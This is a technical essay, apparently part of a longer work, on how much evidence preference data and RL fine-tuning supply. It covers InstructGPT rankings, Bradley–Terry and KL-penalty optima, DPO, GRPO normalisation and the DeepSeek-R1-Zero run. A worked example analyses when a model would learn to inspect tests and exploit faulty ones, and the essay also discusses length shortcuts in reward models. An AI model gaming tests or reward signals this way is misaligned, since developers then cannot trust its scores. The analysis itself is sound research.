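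A posterior also depends only on how good and how complex the solutions are, while gradient descent has to find a path between them. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long this takes. The hypothesis, taken from chemistry, was that the time to a transition should fall exponentially as the drop in free energy grows. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them first memorised their training examples and later learned to add correctly. Larger drops in free energy went with shorter waits, but explained little of the variation in waiting time.

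In a second experiment, on 60 tiny networks that go through several transitions, the trend ran the other way. It reversed again under a different method of detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, and the difference between their energies does not determine that height. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work. A barrier might also explain the mouse's long stay in the corner phase, since gradient descent can settle on a policy because it is easy to reach, even if that policy never has the lowest free energy.

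### How fast evidence accumulates in small transformers

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, took the more direct approach of fitting the relation between training steps and evidence. They trained small transformers on three kinds of synthetic task. One uses D urns, each with its own fixed mixture of coloured balls. The model receives a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next.

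A generalising model counts the balls drawn so far and predicts from the counts, which works for any urn. A memorising model stores the contents of all D training urns and infers which one the balls come from. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training urns but requires more stored information, especially if D is large. At intermediate values of D, the transformers first behaved like the generalising model and later moved towards memorising, the same order as in the regression experiments that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite.

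Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the log odds in favour of memorising as

log odds = N_eff × (loss gap) − (complexity gap), with N_eff = c × N^(1 − a)

N is the number of training steps, and c and a are constants fitted to the models' predictions. Unlike in Watanabe's formula, the complexity gap does not grow with log n. It was estimated by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, then raising the result to a power that was also fitted.

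The form of N_eff comes from how loss falls during training. The gap between the loss and its limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N^a, so later steps improve the model less than earlier ones. Wurgaft and colleagues added up these shrinking amounts over N steps and divided the sum by what an ideal Bayesian learner would gain from one update. The sum grows as N^(1 − a), more slowly than N. If a were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many steps would supply only ten times as much evidence.

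That derivation is rough, so the fit matters more. With three constants for each configuration, the model closely matched the transformers' predictions throughout training, including at combinations of D and N left out of the fitting. The odds it implied correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the transformers were to memorising. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed a, so that evidence grew in proportion to N, the model predicted memorisation far too early, and the gridworld calculation errs in the same direction.

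If the gridworld followed the same kind of curve, with N counted in trajectories and c set to 1, an exponent of about 0.54 would convert 9.5 million trajectories into the 6,100 needed for the first switch. This is only an illustration, because one switch can't determine two constants. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their constants separately for each setting, so none of their exponents carries over to another system. Slower growth also wouldn't explain the order of the mouse's policies.

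The transformers followed the Bayesian curve less closely in some conditions. With a constant learning rate, they tended to level off before they had fully switched to memorising. Gradually lowering the rate helped, but in the regression task it worked when the rate took 500 steps to build up at the start of training and failed when it took 5,000. In the largest urn experiments, with up to 512 urns and 10 million steps, the switch came later than the Bayesian model predicted.

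Every training sequence in these experiments was a fresh, independent sample. The slow growth of evidence therefore has nothing to do with correlated data, and a design effect of the kind statisticians use would not correct for it. It comes from how gradient descent uses the data, and it makes small advantages much slower to take hold. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, the number of steps before the switch is

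N* = (complexity gap / (c × loss gap))^(1/(1 − a))

If a is 0.5, making the loss gap ten times smaller makes the switch take a hundred times as many steps. Under Watanabe's formula, it would take a little over ten times as many. Nobody has fitted such a curve to the post-training of a large language model, so we don't know which rate is more accurate there.

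## Ranked answers in InstructGPT and later preference data

The gridworld agent learned from rewards that its environment computed exactly. Preference fine-tuning starts from human judgements instead, and developers have to decide how many observations each judgement counts as.

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in 2022. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, and therefore roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

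When the team shuffled all these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine is in eight comparisons, so after shuffling it can appear in eight separate updates in one pass. Ouyang and colleagues note that the model also overfitted when they trained for more than one pass, which also repeats answers.

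InstructGPT's developers put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same update and averaged their losses, which greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, so the full pass over the data took about 520 updates.

Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight, as if n were the number of prompts. If OpenAI had summed the losses instead, a prompt with nine answers would have had six times the weight of a prompt with four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as another reason to average.

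### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a reward model's scores for two answers, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The loss on a comparison is minus the log of the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice. If the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the preferred answer scores one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change the loss.

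Watanabe's formula assumes a loss of this kind. A reward model predicts what a labeller will choose, so the data can show its predictions to be more or less probable. A language model that maximises reward makes no such prediction. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten would make its predictions far more confident, and the labels would show whether that confidence was justified. The loss gap δ between two reward models therefore has the natural scale that a reward gap lacks. (Training a language model directly on comparisons uses a similar likelihood, with a coefficient β that sets the scale of the scores.)

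The likelihood of a whole dataset is the product of these probabilities only if the labels are independent given the scores. Comparisons from a single ranking do not meet this condition.

### What a ranking of nine answers is worth

If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison between A and C adds no information because A must also rank above C. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no judgements could come out in 2^36 ways, about 69 billion, but nine answers have only 9!, or 362,880, possible rankings. The full ranking therefore carries at most log₂(9!) bits, about 18.5, instead of 36. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons but carries at most 4.6 bits.

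That limit covers all the information in a ranking, including the labeller's random slips, but only information about the scores helps to choose between reward models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. In this model, the labeller picks a best answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score, then picks the best of the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked.

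When all K answers are about equally good, the Fisher information in such a ranking equals that of

2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

independent comparisons. This comes to 3.8 for four answers and 12.3 for nine. It can never exceed 2K, although the number of pairs grows as K².

OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and treated the pairs as separate observations instead of using the ranking likelihood. Zhu and colleagues proved that this also converges on the right scores, but with a larger variance. By the same kind of calculation, a ranking of nine nearly equal answers holds as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons, and splitting it into pairs recovers the equivalent of 10.8. Treating the 36 pairs as independent would overstate the recovered information by a factor of 3.3 and make the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.8. The factor of 3.3 corresponds to the design effect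 for repeated measurements.

A more cautious count uses only pairs that have no answer in common. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) relies on the fact that such pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce model. A ranking of nine answers gives four of these pairs, compared with 36 comparisons by nominal n and about 12 by its information.

### Labellers, prompts and noisy labels

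Rankings from the same person also all reflect that person's tastes. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new people, although OpenAI had recruited all the labellers through the same screening.

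Even a small shared component matters when each person contributes many rankings. OpenAI's 40 labellers averaged about 830 prompts each. If the difference in loss between two reward models had a correlation of, for illustration, 0.01 between prompts ranked by the same labeller, the 33,207 prompts would be equivalent to about 3,600 independent ones. More rankings from the same 40 people could never raise this above 4,000. This limit applies to conclusions about people in general, but more rankings would still improve predictions of what these 40 prefer.

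Prompts are also clustered by customer. OpenAI's customers supplied 26,584 of the training prompts, an average of 5.35 each. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and accepted at most 200 from any one customer. It also put each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that its accuracy figures would reflect performance on prompts from new customers.

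The answers to a prompt may also be too similar to be informative, especially if they come from one model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this by pairing the two middle-ranked answers out of ten for each prompt. Reward models trained on these pairs were often of little use. Comparing answers to different prompts worked better, and helped most where answers to the same prompt lacked variety.

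*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) instead selected pairs for contrast, pairing the best of N answers with a random one or the worst one. Accuracy was the same with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2. A count of comparisons can thus misstate the effective sample size by a factor of four even when every pair has a different prompt.

Finally, labels are noisy. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each picks the better answer with the same probability q, independently of the others, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so q is about 0.84. A label of that quality carries at most 0.37 bits about which answer is better. In practice, labellers probably disagree mostly on close calls, and some disagreements reflect differences in taste instead of mistakes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found a similar problem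 in public datasets, where an independent reward model often scored the rejected answer higher, although the reward model may have been wrong in some of those cases.

### A shortcut that fails on one comparison in a hundred

Suppose a reward model could learn either of two rules. The length rule ranks the longer answer higher, and the quality rule applies the labellers' criterion. Both rules rank the same answer higher in 99% of comparisons. Labels match the quality rule 84% of the time, and each rule assigns a probability of 84% to the answer it ranks higher.

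The rules have equal losses wherever they agree. Where they disagree, the length rule assigns a probability of 16% to the answer that labellers usually choose. Its expected loss is 0.84 × (−log 0.16) + 0.16 × (−log 0.84), or 1.57, while the quality rule's is 0.44, a difference of 1.13. The rules disagree in one comparison in a hundred, so the average loss gap δ is about 0.0113 per comparison.

If the quality rule's λ is higher by 100, as in the earlier illustration, the critical sample size is about 102,000 comparisons. The quality rule's advantage exceeds random variation much sooner, after about 215 independent comparisons.

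Label noise changes δ in this calculation, while correlation changes n. If labels matched the quality rule 99% of the time, δ would be 0.045 and the switch would come at about 22,000 comparisons. At 60%, δ would be 0.0008 and the switch would come at about 1.8 million. More accurate labels can therefore have the same effect as a much larger number of labels.

Converting 102,000 comparisons into prompts requires a decision about what one ranking is worth:

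| How a ranking counts | Prompts needed, 4 answers each | Prompts needed, 9 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison separately (6 or 36) | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| By its information (3.8 or 12.3) | about 27,000 | about 8,300 |
| As one averaged comparison | 102,000 | 102,000 |

The middle row is approximate because it uses the figures for nearly equal answers. InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts would be enough to favour the quality rule in the first two rows, but they are only about a third of the number needed in the last row, which corresponds to OpenAI's averaged loss.

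It is unclear which row describes real training. OpenAI used Adam, as in the gridworld experiment, so dividing the loss by 36 mainly affects the balance between prompts with different numbers of answers. The gridworld experiment also suggests that gradient descent may need far more data than any of these figures imply.

### A length shortcut in real data

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how a reward model's reliance on answer length changes during training. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once.

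On held-out pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% very early and then stayed about the same. On pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, accuracy began at only 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' did, but this gap shrank with more data and larger models.

The model learned the easy cue first and the exceptions later, which fits the theory. But it improved gradually, which does not fit an abrupt switch between two rules. A model that judged purely by length would have scored 0% on pairs where the shorter answer won, so even the early model combined length with something else. Training may have adjusted this mixture gradually, or many small switches may have added up to a smooth curve.

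There was one abrupt change, in the 72-billion-parameter model. After about 12.6 million pairs, or around update 1,260 of 1,500 with 10,000 pairs per batch, its training loss dropped as the gradient spiked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a better representation of preferences. The drop resembles the transitions in the gridworld, but they did not measure λ, so it is unclear whether the model moved to a more complex solution.

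The 1% disagreement in the worked example is also much smaller than one would expect for a rule as crude as preferring longer answers. If the rules disagreed on 30% of comparisons, the switch would come after only about 2,300 comparisons. By this reasoning, the shortcuts most likely to survive in a large dataset are those with few exceptions.

### How much preference data developers use

Public preference datasets have grown to tens of millions of pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after curation by people and language models. *RightDiff* (2026) uses far fewer, starting from about 109,000 pairs and training on 55,000. For its final 5,000, it selects pairs that an earlier version of the model judged correctly in two to six out of eight attempts, which excludes pairs the model already judges correctly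 almost every time.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset whose sample size could be counted in annotators (227), prompts (5,323), pairs of answers (10,461) or labels (four for each pair). *ResponseRank* draws its smaller training sets one annotator at a time, because drawing comparisons individually could leave unrealistically few from each person.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model instead of human judges. They generated 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, and no answer appeared in more than one comparison.

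| Data | Comparisons | Prompts | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1.2 million | 33,207 | about 40 contractors |
| MultiPref | 10,461, with four labels each | 5,323 | 227 annotators |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 million | – | forum voters |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 million after curation | – | people and language models |
| Aouad and colleagues | 300,000 | 1,000 | one reward model |

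Adding comparisons does not always help. In an early version of their data, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on their starting model. Curated pairs brought steady gains, and a model trained on about 290,000 of them beat the previous best open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Some of the rejected pairs became useful once the team reversed their labels. Adding them raised the largest model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels must have been wrong.

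Careful labeling also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. When they followed a detailed protocol and could look things up or run code, their labels raised it by 3.2 points.

The benefit of more data depends on what the reward model has to learn. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on tests with deliberately planted flaws fell as a power law in the number of pairs. On tests of factual and technical correctness, only the largest model improved consistently. No model did so on tests of subjective preference, possibly in part because the test judges favored longer answers while the models' bias toward length was weakening. A judge model in *CDRRM* (2026) stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, even when it was given 20,000. It used written criteria for each comparison, so it had a much simpler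 rule to learn.

Aouad and colleagues measured the quality of the answers a reward model picked from up to 8,192 candidates. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the improvement over an average answer followed √(log M). For their smallest model, that curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M, although log M fitted almost as well. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

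The best of m random draws from a normal distribution improves only as √(log m), even with perfect ranking. The reward model's accuracy could therefore keep rising while the quality of the best answer barely changed. Such slow growth doesn't mean that later comparisons carry little information, and the curve gives no direct estimate of effective sample size.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of comparisons from that of prompts. The training sets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the two counts rose together. An experimenter could separate them by holding the total at 300,000 comparisons and varying the number of prompts from 1,000 to 300,000. Varying the number of annotators at a fixed number of comparisons would similarly test the effect of annotators.

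## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty, where β takes the place of n

If developers trained a language model to maximise a reward model's scores and nothing else, the best possible model would give only the highest-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference. Training then maximises

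average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model does. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the model being trained. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

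### Deriving the optimum

Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one:

average of [r − β log(π/π_ref)] = −β × average of log[π / (π_ref e^(r/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref e^(r/β) over all possible answers to the prompt. Dividing by Z turns π_ref e^(r/β) into a probability distribution, π*. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in one line, the objective then equals

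β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. In Korbak and colleagues' example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any β.

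### How far a small reward gap moves the odds

Take two answers, a and b, to the same prompt. Z cancels in their ratio, so

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The log odds shift by Δr/β, where Δr is the difference in reward, regardless of the number of episodes. A longer run can bring the model closer to π*, but it does not change π*. In ordinary Bayesian updating the shift would be nδ, so 1/β takes the place of n. Setting β to 0.001 shifts the log odds in π* as much as 1,000 independent observations would justify if each favoured answer a by Δr nats.

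A reward gap of 0.01 moves the log odds by 0.1 nats at β = 0.1, multiplying the odds by 1.1. At β = 0.001 it moves them by 10 nats, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. The same formula applies to two behaviours if all answers showing the same behaviour earn the same reward.

The optimum is determined separately for each prompt, so a gap averaged over many prompts can be misleading. In the earlier programming example, one task in a hundred had a faulty test. Suppose a model could inspect the tests before writing its program, but could not tell beforehand which tests were faulty. Inspecting would change its answers on all 100 tasks and gain 0.01 on average, so at β = 0.1 the penalty would almost entirely suppress inspection. If the model behaved differently only on the faulty task, the gap there would be 1, and the shift would be 10 nats at the same β. The penalty also depends only on answers,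 so it cannot favour one motive over another if both lead to identical answers on every prompt.

### Published values of β

*ReviewGuard* (2026), a small project on peer review, used β = 0.1. The default β in Hugging Face's widely used training library was 0.04 when Vojnovic and Yun wrote *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.04 in small controlled experiments and 0.001 for a language model trained on school mathematics.

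Other runs have no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many reasoning projects switch it off. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, did so because the reference model would not fit in memory on their two processors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

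The table shows what the formula gives for each β if training uses raw rewards, although most of these runs rescale rewards first.

| β | Example | Shift from a gap of 0.01 | Final share of a behaviour that began at 0.1% | Gap that brings a one-in-a-million behaviour to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 nats | 0.11% | 1.4 |
| 0.04 | *Target Policy Optimization* | 0.25 nats | 0.13% | 0.55 |
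| 0.001 | *DeepSeek-R1* | 10 nats | 96% | 0.014 |
| 0 | *Aryabhata 2* | unlimited | 100% | any |

In the last column, the behaviour's initial rarity plays the same role as complexity in the free energy formula. A behaviour that starts with probability one in a million must gain 13.8 nats to become as likely as the alternative, so the reward gap must be at least 13.8β.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which row a run resembles. *AGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001, and its single-attempt scores differed by less than two percentage points on each of five benchmarks. The formula predicts little difference because the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 1, which allows a shift of 1,000 nats even at β = 0.001. For a behaviour whose reward is only 0.001 higher, the three settings would allow shifts of unlimited size, 2 nats and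 1 nat, respectively.

### When the reference moves

The limit of Δr/β holds only while the reference stays fixed. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which makes 26 periods. If training reached the optimum in every period, the shifts would add up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the optimum in period i is then the same as with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. Over 26 periods, a gap of 0.01 could move the log odds by 260 nats at β = 0.001, and by 2.6 nats even at β = 0.1.

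With resets, the length of the run matters again, through the number of periods. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains why developers want resets. As its run went on, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank, as expected near the optimum. Resetting the reference let the model keep improving. *Target Policy Optimization* goes further in its controlled experiments, measuring the penalty from the model that generated the latest batch. This limits how far each batch can move the model, but not how far the whole run can. Without the penalty, the baseline method got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of an episode.

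### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It runs the formula for the optimum backwards. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1, written entirely in terms of the language model:

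P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

where s is the shift in the log odds of answer 1 over answer 2, relative to the reference. DPO adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The number of comparisons, n, affects how precisely the reward gap is estimated, while β controls how far fine-tuning moves the policy for a given gap. Suppose labellers prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23 with 100 independent comparisons and about 0.023 with 10,000, but the true gap is 1 in both cases. At the optimum, fine-tuning shifts the log-odds between the two answers by the gap divided by β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5.

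Lowering β is therefore no substitute for collecting data. If labellers are indifferent between two answers, 400 comparisons will typically give an estimated gap of around 0.1 in either direction. This error shifts the log-odds by 1 nat at β = 0.1 and by 100 nats at β = 0.001. The model trained with β = 0.001 would almost always give the same one of two equally good answers.

In DPO, as with a reward model, the choice between a simple and a complex solution depends on the number of comparisons, because the loss is again a log probability. β can also fail to keep the model close to the reference model. If each pair of answers has only one label, and the model is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two answers grows, whatever β is. Only the end of training or the influence of other examples then stops the model from moving further.

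### Rewards have no natural scale

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, and the same effect on a posterior built from rewards as multiplying n by ten. Statisticians face the same problem when they replace a likelihood with a loss of their own choosing. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that the coherent way to update is

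posterior weight ∝ prior weight × e^(−w × total loss)

The constant w, which statisticians usually call the learning rate, sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. (It is unrelated to the learning rate of gradient descent.) *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) gives an example with normally distributed data, in which w and n enter the posterior only as a product. A hundred observations at w = 0.1 therefore give the same posterior as ten observations with the same average at w = 1.

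For a log-likelihood, w = 1 is the natural choice. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that such an update is ordinary Bayesian updating only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and terms that depend only on the data. For other losses, they regard w as part of the decision problem, which the analyst must set deliberately. They also show that a model's overall evidence is not well defined for these losses, because adding a data-only term changes the evidence but not the posterior. That term cancels when comparing two regions under the same loss, but the choice of w still matters.

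Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set w. One is to decide how many observations the prior should count as. Another is to choose w so that a single observation is expected to contribute as much loss as the prior does. With squared-error loss, a normal prior and data with variance σ², the second method gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same value as a normal likelihood.

Later methods mostly choose w by checking the posterior against the data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four of them. One targets good predictions, one matches the expected gain in information to that of ordinary Bayesian updating, and one matches the posterior to a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by reweighting the data at random. The fourth adjusts w until 95% intervals contain the target value in about 95% of resampled data sets.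 It tended to produce the most reliable intervals, but it requires a lot of computation because each resampled data set needs its own posterior. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) reduces this computation by reusing posterior samples.

Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, chooses w so that the posterior is as spread out as the estimate would be if one repeated the study. This usually takes only two posterior fits. For clustered data, the method measures the estimate's spread by reweighting whole clusters. In the blood pressure example, where a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 8.5, this gives w = 1/8.5. Multiplying w by the 1,600 measurements gives 188, the same as Jones's figure.

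A single w may not suit every quantity in a model, just as a single effective sample size may not. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) corrects the posterior samples afterwards, so that in large samples the choice of w does not affect the uncertainty. The method also allows for dependent data.

None of these methods gives a correct β for a language model. Tanaka's method calibrates the spread around a single best parameter value, but choosing between solutions A and B means comparing two distant regions. Statisticians can also use repeated sampling to check whether an interval contains the truth as often as it should, but a developer chooses β based on how far the model should move, which repeated sampling can't determine.

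### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, removes the scale of the reward by dividing each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. Multiplying all the rewards by ten therefore has no effect, but the weight given to a small difference in reward now depends on what else varies in the group.

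Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts earn exactly 1 and the last earns 1.01, perhaps because of a small bonus for format. The group's standard deviation is 0.0024, so the last rollout's advantage is 3.9, the same as if it had earned 1 and the others 0. If half of the rollouts had failed and earned 0, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 and the bonus would add about 0.02 to the advantage. A small reward has the most influence on prompts where the model's answers are otherwise equally good. Vojnovic and Yun note that in a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters.

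Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO does not settle at π_ref e^(r/β)/Z. The gradient of its penalty belongs to the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, so the policy settles where

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

with A(y) the average advantage of answer y. Take a behaviour that starts at 0.1% and earns 0.01 more than the alternative, with β = 0.04 and very large groups. If nothing else affects the reward, the formula puts the behaviour's final share at 99.8%, and it would be the same for a gap of one millionth. If random variation gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.5, the final share is only 0.2%. With raw rewards and the ordinary penalty, it would be 0.13% in both cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a corrected estimate of the penalty's gradient, which removes the reversed direction but leaves the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

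With right-or-wrong rewards, the division also changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from one prompt is the group's standard deviation times a contrast between its right and wrong answers. Without the division, the contrast is multiplied by the square of the standard deviation. A prompt that the model solves once in 16 attempts therefore has 48% of the weight of one it solves eight times with the division, and 23% without it. They calculate that, across 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raises very easy and very hard prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

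A group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing under either rule. On the same problems, this would happen to 44% of groups of eight, so counting every episode overstates how many supply a training signal. Adding even a tiny second reward would give many of these groups a training signal, but only from that reward.

Some developers leave out the division, as in Aryabhata 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that doing so gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few attempts succeed, and these may be the most useful prompts.

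### What the optimum leaves out

π* is the best of all possible policies, whereas Watanabe's formula compares regions of a network's parameters. The optimum therefore has no λ log n term. It depends on how likely the reference was to give an answer, and not on how complicated a network must be to give it. The two can come apart. A pretrained model might readily imitate a complicated behaviour that is common in its training text, while a simple behaviour that never appears there starts with a tiny probability. Real training also changes parameters that all prompts share, so the network may not be able to reach π* on every prompt at once.

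A run may also end far from the optimum. In the training of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open reasoning model, the KL divergence from the reference grew gradually. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping the run once the model has moved a given distance. In such cases, the length of the run limits the effect of small advantages more than β does.

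Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the delay can be extreme. They construct a single prompt for which the starting model gives a best answer in at least about one in six attempts. Even with exact gradients, simple policy-gradient training can first make the best answer extremely rare while the average reward rises, because probability moves to answers that are good but not the best. The best answer then has almost no influence on the gradient, and the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the required reward approaches the maximum. A KL penalty to the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare. Regularly resetting the reference model helps because each stage can then use a stronger penalty.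 The construction is a worst case, and experiments are needed to show how quickly real models approach their optimum.

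## DeepSeek-R1-Zero counted in steps, prompts, episodes, tokens and bits

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025. It made the model by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, using reinforcement learning with checked answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. DeepSeek published enough detail to count the run's data in several units, and the counts range from 10,400 to more than 20 billion.

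### Counting the run

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a single update of the model. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 episodes. The whole run therefore had 332,800 prompt draws and 5,324,800 episodes. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, so the run had only 650 rounds of answering.

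The number of different prompts is less certain. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the run lasted 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training prompts, which implies 208,000 prompts. However, its list of reinforcement learning data contains only about 80,000 reasoning prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic. The run would have gone through these about four times.

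Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates from DeepSeek's graphs that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps. At that length, the 5.3 million episodes would contain about 21 billion tokens. The true total is probably higher, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200 and the answers became much longer. When ARC Prize tested the finished model on its benchmark of visual puzzles, the model used an average of 11,000 tokens per puzzle. If answers in the last 2,200 steps averaged that length, the total would be about 29 billion. Given the length limits, the total cannot exceed 211 billion.

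### The same gap in every unit

The posterior moves from the simpler solution A to the higher-reward solution B when n/log n exceeds δλ/δ. For each way of counting n, the table gives the smallest gap δ at which the posterior would favour B by the end of the run, again assuming for illustration that B's λ is higher by 100. The last column converts that gap to reward per episode.

| Unit | n | n / log n | Smallest gap per unit | Same gap per episode |
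|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,400 | 1,120 | 0.089 | 0.00017 |
| Different prompts | 208,000 | 17,000 | 0.0059 | 0.00023 |
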